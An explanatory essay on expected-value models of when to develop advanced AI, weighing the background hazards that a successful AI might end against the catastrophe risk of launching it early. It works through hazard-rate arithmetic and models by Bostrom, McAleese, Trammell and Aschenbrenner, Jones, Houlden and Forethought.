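# Expected-value reasoning about accelerating AI when speed lowers one risk and raises another

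## The choice and the terms needed to weigh it

When advanced AI arrives depends on how much money, computing power and talent developers put into it and on what governments allow. Philosophers, and more recently economists, have asked whether an earlier or later arrival would be better, given that AI might cause a catastrophe but might also prevent others. They usually compare the options by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. An option with a 90 percent chance of a result worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of a result worth nothing has an expected value of 90. Applying this method to AI means calculating the expected value of each possible pace of development and choosing the pace with the highest.

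Most of this literature concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. A catastrophe here is an irreversible disaster such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, though individual writers define it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts anything that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Their probabilities refer to different events, so they aren't directly comparable.

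### Who is choosing

One version of the question treats humanity as a single decision-maker choosing how fast to develop AI. Going faster leaves less time to make AI safe. Going slower leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that a well-behaved AI might remove, such as pandemics, war and ordinary disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) stresses that neither path is safe. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people will keep dying every day, and he expects the background risk of catastrophe to grow as other powerful technologies mature. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The daily risk of a fatal heart attack is small but accumulates, while the operation carries a large immediate risk, and a better surgeon may be available next year. The analogy captures the timing problem well but leaves out consent,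 because whoever launches a superintelligence also gambles with everyone else's life.

In the other version, the choice is made by one country or company with a competitor. If it holds back, the rival may build the technology anyway. The developer therefore weighs the risk of an accident with its own system against what the rival would do with the technology, including any accident the rival might have. Bostrom raised this difficulty in 2002, when he asked how much national bans on a dangerous technology would improve safety if less scrupulous countries kept developing it.

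A developer can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. How much it can pace depends on its lead, the number of months it is ahead of its closest rival. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Gan uses these figures and so treats a year as the longest delay the leader can accept.

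The two versions can have opposite answers given the same facts. Humanity might do best to wait even though each developer, reasoning alone, does best to hurry. Economists study this conflict with models of races, for example in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026).

### Hazard rates

For a risk that persists for years, the hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − e^(−H).

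In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if the earlier months passed safely. This difference hardly matters when the cumulative hazard is small, but it does when the hazard is large. For example, a cumulative hazard of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability.

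The same formula shows why never building AI is not automatically the cautious option. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the probability of surviving to a given date as e^(−H), where H is the area under the hazard-rate curve up to that date. If the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, H grows without limit and the probability of survival falls towards zero. At 0.3 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 26 percent over a century and 95 percent over a thousand years. Long-run survival therefore requires something, such as AI, other technology or better policy, to bring the hazard rate down towards zero.

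In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state hazard, which accumulates with the time spent in a situation, from step hazard, which comes from making an advance. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes and nuclear war as examples of state hazards, whose cumulative probability rises every year. Its example of a step hazard is the creation of the first superintelligence, which produces a sudden spike in risk. People can reduce their exposure to a state hazard by leaving the dangerous state sooner, whereas the danger from a step hazard depends on how well prepared they are when they take the step.

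State hazard has two sources. Background hazard comes from everything other than AI. Operating hazard comes from AI systems already running, which have more chances to do harm the longer they stay in use. Gan's model covers operating hazard and step hazard, and he points out that spreading the same capability gains over more months adds operating hazard without changing step hazard. A full pause prevents new steps while it lasts, but existing systems keep running. Delay makes the next step less dangerous only if somebody uses the time to make that step safer.

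Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly conclude that if each risky experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, running all the experiments sooner changes when a disaster might happen but not how likely it is.

### A ten-year example

Suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if humanity builds it now, but a 6 percent risk if humanity waits ten years, because safety research improves. Suppose also that a successful AI ends a background hazard of 0.3 percent a year. These numbers are illustrative. If we assume for now that all catastrophes are equally bad and all forms of survival are equally good, the option with the highest probability of survival also has the highest expected value.

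Building now gives a 90.0 percent chance of survival. Waiting means first getting through ten years of background hazard, which total H = 0.03, so the chance of reaching the launch is e^(−0.03), or about 97.0 percent. Multiplying this by the 94 percent chance that the launch then goes well gives about a 91.2 percent chance of survival, a little over one percentage point higher than building now.

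If the background hazard is raised to 1 percent a year and nothing else changes, the chance of reaching the launch drops to about 90.5 percent, and the chance of survival after waiting is about 85 percent. Building now gives a chance of survival five percentage points higher than waiting.

The answer flips where the two options give equal survival, at a background hazard of ln(0.94/0.90) ÷ 10, or about 0.43 percent a year. Below that rate humanity should wait the ten years, and above it humanity should build now. (The example allows only two dates. Finding the best date among all possible ones is the subject of models of optimal waiting times.)

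Natural dangers add almost nothing to the background hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts them below one in 870,000 a year. McAleese adds the human-made state hazards, using figures from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, and gave a similar figure for climate change. McAleese's total is roughly 0.003 percent a year, less than a hundredth of the break-even rate in the example. He guesses that each year of safety research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, about 300 times the state hazard that the year adds.

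This case for delay depends on when the risks outside AI arrive, because most of them come from technologies that do not fully exist yet. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, and McAleese combines this with Ord's estimates for other and unforeseen human-made dangers to reach about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over a hundred years, 8 percent is a hazard of about 0.08 percent a year, and waiting is still the better choice in the example. If the whole 8 percent fell within the ten years of waiting, the hazard would be about 0.83 percent a year and building now would be better. McAleese therefore leaves open whether these other technologies justify speeding AI up. He also describes the one point a year, and the 50 percent risk he assigned to a superintelligence built in 2022, as very uncertain personal estimates.

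### The order in which technologies arrive

The timing of AI relative to other dangerous technologies may matter a good deal. In 2002 Bostrom made this a principle, which he called differential technological development. He thought governments probably cannot permanently stop a technology that is feasible and commercially valuable, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban would be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before new biological weapons.

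In McAleese's round figures, other new technologies carry an 8 percent step hazard and AI carries a 10 percent step hazard. If the other technologies come first, humanity has to survive both steps, and its chance of doing so is 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83 percent, leaving aside the remaining background hazard. If AI comes first and a successful AI makes the other technologies safe, the chance is 90 percent. Developing AI first therefore raises the chance of survival by about seven percentage points without making AI any safer.

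Suppose that delaying AI by ten years lowers its own risk to 6 percent. If the other technologies arrive during the delay, the chance of survival is 0.92 × 0.94, or about 86 percent, which is worse than launching AI immediately. If governments can hold the other technologies back until AI is ready, the chance is 94 percent. In this example, a decade of safety work on AI raises the chance of survival by about four percentage points whichever technology comes first, while having AI come first raises it by seven or more.

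Bostrom concluded in 2002 that getting superintelligence early was desirable. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that superintelligence would help with other dangers, whereas advanced nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. McAleese objects that rushing to develop AI first takes away time needed to make it safe, which could cancel the gain. He prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies, though he concedes that the necessary coordination may be hard. That difficulty is a serious problem for the 94 percent option, which depends on governments restraining several fields at once.

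By 2014 Bostrom's emphasis had changed. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, he thought the state hazards of the world before AI were low compared with the step hazard of AI, so he saw fast progress in computer hardware as broadly undesirable.

### What every calculation needs

Such a calculation requires four inputs: the probability of each outcome, its severity, how quickly waiting reduces the risk, and how rivals behave. Small changes to any of them can reverse the conclusion of the ten-year example.

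One probability that is easy to overlook is the chance that a successful AI ends the other dangers. If the AI only halved the background hazard, the break-even rate would double to about 0.87 percent a year. What belongs in the background hazard also depends on whose interests are counted. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now, so the hazard includes ordinary deaths. His working figure of 40 years of remaining life corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, far above the break-even rate. On the impersonal view, which also counts all future people, the dangers that matter most are those that could end or permanently damage humanity's future.

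The example treated all disasters alike, but their severity affects the choice. Bostrom's 2002 paper distinguishes terminal disasters from endurable ones, such as a conventional world war, from which humanity could eventually recover. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, building now was clearly better. But if each background disaster destroys only a tenth of the future's value and AI still arrives on schedule, waiting is better, with an expected loss of about 7 percent against 10 percent for building now. Waiting also delays AI's benefits. In the original case, with a hazard of 0.3 percent a year, building now becomes the better choice if ten years without those benefits would lose more than about 1.3 percent of the value of survival.

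The choice also depends on how fast waiting reduces the risk. If ten years of research bring AI risk down only to 8 percent, the break-even rate falls to about 0.22 percent a year, and at a background hazard of 0.3 percent humanity should build now. Gan calls the rate at which research reduces AI risk the productivity of safety research, and he notes that nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

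The example also assumed that nobody else would launch during the ten years. Suppose instead that if a developer waits, a less careful rival may launch almost at once, with a 14 percent risk of catastrophe. At the original background hazard, waiting is then the better choice only if the chance of the rival launching is below about 23 percent. That threshold is based only on the risk of catastrophe. If the developer also thinks that a world shaped by the rival's AI would be worth a tenth less than one shaped by its own, even when neither AI causes a catastrophe, the threshold drops to about 9 percent.

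## Theory: timing that gives the best chance of avoiding any catastrophe

In the simplest models, a single decision-maker with no rivals picks the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival, regardless of how long this delays the benefits of AI. The impersonal view gives a reason to ignore the delay. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that very advanced technology could support a huge population of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses an enormous number of good lives. He nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace, where safety means the probability that humanity ever reaches that future.

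Suppose the future could last a billion years and each year is worth the same. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total value, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth ten million years. A delay of a few decades therefore matters far less than even a small change in risk.

This reasoning works only if distant years count as much as near ones. For a decision-maker who discounts future welfare by 2 percent a year, a ten-year delay would reduce the future's value by about 18 percent.

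### The best date for a launch

Let b be the background hazard, which for now stays constant. Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe if humanity launches a superintelligence today, and suppose that safety research reduces this risk at a rate s, so that after T years it is p = p0·e^(−sT). A launch that goes well ends all other dangers, and one that goes badly is a catastrophe. The probability of survival is then

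S(T) = e^(−bT) × (1 − p0·e^(−sT)).

As in the ten-year example, this multiplies the chance of reaching the launch by the chance that it goes well. The benefit of waiting slightly longer is s·p, the amount by which research cuts the launch risk. The loss is b·(1 − p), because a background catastrophe makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting helps as long as s·p is larger than b·(1 − p), which is true when p is above b/(b + s). The best time to launch is when p has fallen to that threshold, after a delay of ln(p0·(b + s)/b) ÷ s years.

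The table applies this to a launch risk of 20 percent today, so launching at once always gives an 80 percent chance of survival.

| Background hazard (b) | Rate at which AI risk falls (s) | Launch when AI risk reaches | Best delay | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 10% a year | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 1% a year | 10% a year | 9.1% | 8 years | 84.0% |
| 0.1% a year | 2% a year | 4.8% | 72 years | 88.6% |
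| 1% a year | 2% a year | 33.3% | none | 80.0% |

Slower safety research can lengthen the best delay when the background hazard is low, because waiting for slow progress is then relatively safe. When the hazard is high, slower research can eliminate the delay, because the progress doesn't make up for the danger of waiting. In that case, 20 percent is already below the threshold for delay.

Launching too late can do less harm than launching too early. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent and s at 10 percent, launching twenty years too early gives a 91.7 percent chance of survival, while launching twenty years too late gives 95.0 percent. But at a background hazard of 1 percent, even the best delay, eight years, raises the chance of survival by only four percentage points, and a twenty-year delay is slightly worse than launching immediately.

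An exponential decline in p simplifies the arithmetic, but a more general rule holds for any path of p. Humanity should wait as long as the proportional growth rate of the launch's chance of success exceeds the background hazard rate. If research stalls and will not restart, humanity should launch immediately, however high the remaining risk. Even a launch with a 90 percent chance of catastrophe would be better than never launching, because a constant background hazard makes extinction certain eventually. This recommendation assumes that only AI can ever reduce the background hazard.

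The threshold also depends on whose survival is at stake. A government may face a 1 percent annual hazard of being destroyed in a nuclear war when the annual hazard of human extinction is only 0.1 percent. With s at 10 percent, the government would accept a launch risk of 9 percent, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1 percent. The thresholds differ even if the government agrees with everyone else about how dangerous the AI is.

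### McAleese's rule of thumb

McAleese used a straight line instead of an exponential curve. He guessed a rate of one percentage point a year from a 50 percent start, which would have researchers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want, in about fifty years. He expected diminishing returns as researchers used up the easy ideas, but he also expected the number of researchers to grow and their work to become more relevant as the design of the first superintelligence became clearer. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out.

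From this McAleese derived a rule of thumb that humanity should speed AI up if each year without it adds more than about 1 percent to other existential risks, and otherwise delay it. In the launch formula, the cut-off depends on the launch risk. When that risk is 50 percent, a one-point cut in AI risk is worth a year's wait if the background hazard is no more than 2 percent a year, because a background catastrophe would destroy a future that had only an even chance of going well. The cut-off drops towards 1 percent as AI becomes safer. For a background hazard of 1.5 percent a year, the formula recommends waiting about 17 years, until the launch risk has fallen to 33 percent, whereas McAleese's rule recommends speeding AI up from the start.

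At hazards below 1 percent the two agree, and with a straight-line decline in AI risk the best delay is the full fifty years. The best delay also depends on the shape of the decline. If AI risk instead falls exponentially, still starting at 50 percent and initially dropping one point a year, the best delay at a background hazard of 0.1 percent is about 118 years, because the last few points take so long to remove. Nobody has data that would distinguish these curves.

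McAleese calculated that if state hazards were the only other danger, humanity could wait a thousand years without much added risk, but he expected another dangerous technology to arrive long before then. He also gave reasons why AI risk might not fall steadily during a delay. If computer hardware keeps getting cheaper, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no money for a safety team. War or worsening relations between countries could encourage reckless development. Any of these changes would reduce s and could make it negative, in which case waiting has no safety benefit.

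### Why faster progress can shorten a dangerous period

In the launch model, humanity faces a constant danger until AI removes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead let the danger change as technology in general advances. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology. Humanity passes through each level once, and the risk it faces at that level is the hazard rate multiplied by the time it spends there.

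Suppose a dangerous range of technology carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a year and humanity takes forty years to cross it. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, which means an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If all technology moves twice as fast, the crossing takes twenty years and the chance is 9.5 percent.

People living through such an acceleration might see the hazard rate rise, since they would reach the dangerous levels sooner. But over the whole path, moving faster either reduces the total risk or leaves it unchanged. A catastrophe is certain at any speed if the hazard rate never falls towards zero, but if the rate eventually falls far enough, getting there sooner means less time in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological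 dangers of the following century again, and if such shocks kept happening, a catastrophe would presumably occur eventually.

The result requires every influence on the hazard rate to speed up together, and it can fail badly otherwise. In the paper's example, the hazard rate equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with calendar time t as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2, and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology instead grows like (1 + t)^1.5 while the safety factor stays on the same schedule, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

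This is probably the main difference between the case for speed and the case for delay. In the launch model, safety improves as time passes, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model it arrives along with other technology. AI safety research may well depend on both. Researchers need years to develop ideas and train colleagues, but McAleese's point about relevance suggests that they also learn more when they can study systems close to the dangerous ones. To that extent, a year in which AI stands still reduces p by less than a year of ordinary development does.

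### What spending on safety adds

The basic model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can give up consumption for safety, either by banning risky production methods or by paying for protection such as pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society actually enjoys, consumption is A·x and

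hazard rate = k·A^α·x^β,

where k is a constant. The exponent α sets how quickly new technology raises the hazard, and β sets how strongly sacrifices lower it. They assume that β is larger than α. A society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety would then see the hazard rate fall.

When people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and the future they might lose less, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more. Eventually the planner gives up some consumption to pay for safety, and the hazard rate then starts to fall. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used it to describe pollution in countries that grow rich.

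Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on a parameter, γ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. In that case the hazard rate eventually falls at (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) times the growth rate of technology. If γ is 1 or less, people continue to value extra consumption so much that the hazard rate falls too slowly or settles at a positive level, and a catastrophe is certain.

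Their simulation uses γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, technology growth of 2 percent a year, and a hazard rate today of about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. By the formula, the hazard rate eventually declines by only 0.4 percent a year, which helps explain why so much risk remains.

Jumping ten years ahead in all technology would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. That gain would disappear if the jump also added a one-off risk of just over 1 percent, for example by causing an AI launch before safety researchers were ready. In the launch model, ten years of research at a rate of 10 percent cuts AI risk from 20 percent to about 7 percent. The two figures come from different assumptions, but comparing them suggests that a small loss of AI safety would outweigh the benefit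 of general growth.

In the model, faster growth also makes the planner willing to spend more on safety before the extra wealth arrives, because expecting a richer future makes survival more valuable to her. Much of this depends on the planner choosing well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could weaken or reverse their conclusion, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. They also say that their case for growth is not an argument against regulation, since faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

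### When speed itself is dangerous

The danger considered so far comes from technology humanity already has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step hazard, the danger from developing new technology, which they call transition risk. In their model, the yearly transition hazard is proportional to the speed of technological development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the years needed to develop a given set of technologies but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so the total transition risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1).

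If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, as when each experiment carries a fixed risk. If ζ is below 1, faster development lowers total risk. If ζ is above 1, the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, so faster development raises total risk. For example, when ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. ζ could be above 1 for AI if developers who train several generations of systems in quick succession have less time to learn from each one.

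Safety spending makes the condition less strict. Once the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. This result has limited relevance to present policy, partly because the cut-off stays at 1 until safety spending starts, which does not happen for about 25 years in the simulation. The higher cut-off also depends on one safety effort protecting against several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to catch a pandemic early, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory must buy separately.

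In a version of the paper released in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth can increase consumption and reduce risk at the same time. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, they add that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the speed with the lowest risk may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

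Let v be the speed of development, with today's speed equal to 1. Suppose the state hazard is a per year and the hazard from new experiments is c·v² per year. Covering a fixed amount of technological ground takes time proportional to 1/v, so the total risk is proportional to a/v + c·v, which is lowest at v = √(a/c). If experiments at today's speed are four times as dangerous as the existing state of the world, the safest speed is half today's, and if they are a quarter as dangerous, it is twice today's. Stopping is safest only when a is zero.

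2PM concludes from the paper that slowing down usually increases the total danger and that people escape risk by moving faster. The mathematics does not support a conclusion that strong. A best speed above zero means that permanent stagnation is not the best choice, but humanity may already be moving faster than the best speed. The result also concerns technology as a whole, so it would not settle how fast to develop AI even if somebody had measured a and c.

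### Whether AI removes other dangers or adds to them

Both the launch model and McAleese's calculation assume that a successful AI ends the background hazard. McAleese's assumption follows from his definitions, under which an aligned superintelligence would not be a danger itself and would be powerful enough to eliminate every other risk. But power alone may not be enough, because people would have to agree to use the AI for that purpose, and some dangers, such as conflict between groups that each control a powerful AI, might persist or get worse.

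Suppose a hazard r remains after a successful launch, and the decision-maker wants to maximise the chance of surviving to a fixed date well after the launch. The launch formula still works if b − r replaces b, because waiting adds only the hazard that AI would have removed. If AI removes half of a 1 percent background hazard, the best delay rises from 8 years to 14. If running the AI adds as much danger as it removes, waiting does not lower the chance of survival.

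AI may also raise the background hazard before anyone builds a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give engineered pandemics as the leading example in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the skills and access needed to create new pathogens. They expect AI assistants to increase that number by orders of magnitude, and the chance of an engineered pandemic to grow in proportion. The proportionality is an assumption, because most people who could make such a weapon don't want to. They also argue that defenders are at a disadvantage, since an outbreak can spread around the world before anyone has an effective response.

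If weaker AI systems raised the background hazard from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the best delay would shrink from 30 years to 8. This is a reason to start any pause early as well as a reason to hurry, because the hazard is lower if the pause begins before dangerous assistants are widely available. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better biosecurity and restricted access to the most dangerous models. Both would lower the background hazard directly and let humanity wait longer for a safer superintelligence.

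Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note about when work on AI risk does the most good, raises the same concern about pandemics and adds the danger of a great-power war in the run-up to superintelligence. All else equal, these risks favour making that period as short as possible. But Forethought also expects AI to strengthen defences against biological attack and perhaps to improve government decisions. It weakly expects the wider spread of today's capabilities to do more good than harm.

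### Whether a later future is worth as much

Bostrom argues that delay loses almost no value as long as humanity survives. Forethought disputes the idea that all surviving futures have similar value. As a measure of the future's value, two of its researchers separately estimated the probability of a nearly ideal future, given that AI does not take over, if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One estimated 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and the other estimated 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

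Both put 2035 first. They thought an early and sudden transition was more likely to let a handful of people seize control, for instance through a coup carried out with AI, and to lock in hastily chosen values. They considered a late transition worse mainly because China would have more chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and they thought extreme concentration of power was more likely under Chinese dominance. Pandemics and war made little difference to their totals.

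These estimates can be used in the launch model because a yearly loss of value affects the best date in the same way as background hazard. If value changed smoothly between the three dates, it would rise by about 3 to 5 percent a year until 2035 and then fall by about 5 to 7 percent a year. (The probabilities listed for the 0.14 multiply to about 0.16, which would make the later fall in that estimate about 5.5 percent a year.) The totals already include other catastrophes, so these rates replace b. Before 2035, humanity should wait whatever the launch risk, because both safety and value are improving. After 2035, with s at 10 percent, it should launch at any risk below about 30 to 40 percent. The value estimates therefore make 2035 the best date for almost any plausible p0.

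Forethought did not intend readers to rely on its figures that heavily. The researchers described several inputs as guesses they could not justify in detail. They also said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

The estimates also compare worlds in which AI happens to arrive at different times, so they don't measure the effect of deliberately delaying it. Forethought expects a later transition to be more gradual partly because a late arrival would suggest that AI progress is inherently difficult. A government that delayed AI until 2035 would not make progress inherently harder, so it might gain years to prepare but still face a sudden transition.

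## Theory: economic growth and longer lives against the chance of extinction

A planner who cares only about survival would never accept extra risk in return for higher living standards, but most people do, for instance when they take a dangerous job for better pay. Economists use these choices to put extinction and material gains on the same scale. Their usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in their chance of dying, divided by the size of the cut. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use about that figure when they set safety rules.

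In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI and asks what chance of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. The figures below come from the 2023 working-paper version.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that raises growth from zero to 10 percent a year, about five times the long-run American rate. While the AI runs, the risk that everyone dies (the operating hazard, δ) is 1 percent a year. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever.

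For a 40-year-old American with 40 years left and a life valued at $10 million, each remaining year is worth $250,000, or about six times average consumption. Call this ratio v. Running AI for another year raises consumption by g = 10 percent but brings an expected loss of δ × v, where δ is the annual chance of extinction. The planner should therefore run the AI until v reaches g/δ, which is 10 if δ is 1 percent. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5, and since v is already about 6, the planner should never start. The break-even δ is about 1.7 percent. Jones says he made up the 1 and 2 percent values for illustration.

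As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people value survival more as they get richer, so v rises. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The results below assume a 1 percent hazard, with consumption c set to 1 today and death counted as zero.

| γ | Utility of a year of life | Value of a year, v | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
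|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 to utility, however rich people already are. A 55-fold increase raises utility from 6 to 10. Multiplying 10 by a 67 percent chance of survival gives an expected utility of 6.7, which is better than the 6 people have without AI.

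When γ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 to utility, the second adds 0.25, and utility can never exceed 7. Forty years of AI would give people a utility of just under 7 and a 67 percent chance of survival, for an expected value of about 4.7, which is 22 percent worse than having no AI. The best plan is to stop after 4.5 years, which gives about 6.08, little more than 1 percent better than having no AI.

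The curvature of utility, γ, determines how long the planner continues, and therefore how much total risk she accepts. It doesn't affect whether she starts, because v is 6 today for any γ.

It also means people can reasonably disagree about the same AI. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1 in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), but they also consider lower values because the few people who decide whether to deploy a transformative AI may be unusually willing to take risks. So a γ of 1 or less may describe developers' choices more accurately than the public's preferences.

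### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the operating hazard with a step hazard. The planner either adopts AI permanently, with a one-time chance of killing everyone, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

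| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The third column of results is for an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. At a γ of 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. At those values, the planner would accept only slightly more risk for infinite wealth than for 10 percent growth, because utility is already close to its ceiling.

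Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, reports Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines and electronics that nobody could buy a thousand years ago. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 when γ is 2, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth would rise from 7 percent to about 19 percent.

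Halving mortality makes a much larger difference than growth. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life do not, so a lower death rate offsets extinction risk directly. If a person faces an extinction hazard δ and an ordinary death rate m, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters to that person. At a γ of 2, halving mortality with no extra growth would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent.

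This result assumes that people would never get the longer lives without AI. If ordinary medicine would have halved mortality after twenty years anyway, the acceptable risk for AI with 10 percent growth falls from 29 to about 12 percent. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much sooner AI would deliver the cures, which Jones's model does not estimate.

### Ordinary growth and the option to wait

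Houlden changed two of Jones's assumptions: he let consumption grow by 2 percent a year when the AI is off, and he spread the risk over the years in which it runs. With near-logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the best running time falls from 37 to 15 years. With more sharply diminishing utility, the planner may not start the AI at all. For example, if γ is 2 and the discount rate is 2 percent, the benefit of a first year of AI is only about 60 percent of the expected loss from extinction. AI adds eight points of growth rather than ten, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to get richer anyway.

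If AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, ordinary growth makes much less difference to the result.

Houlden's second change was to let the planner pause before deployment while researchers make the AI safer. He first tested a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent annual hazard, and assumed that the pause cuts the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The planner always ran the safer AI for longer. The pause raised total welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause cut the hazard to 0.9 percent. The effects ranged from a gain of 3.27 percent of the future's discounted value to losses of about 0.4 percent, which arise because people wait longer for fast growth.

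He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of the pause. The best pauses in his original table included ones of 5 and 13 years, which at 10 percent a year cut the annual hazard from 1 percent to 0.6 and 0.27 percent. In other cases it was best not to pause. He concluded that pausing was best only if safety progressed quickly and either utility diminished slowly or the discount rate was low.

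That conclusion no longer holds as he wrote it. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code behind the table had settled on local optima, plans that beat similar plans but not all possible ones. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases where the table shows no pause. He left the old table in place and linked to the new code, so a reader who looks only at the table will underestimate the case for pausing. The correction affects only the choice of pause length, not the six-month test.

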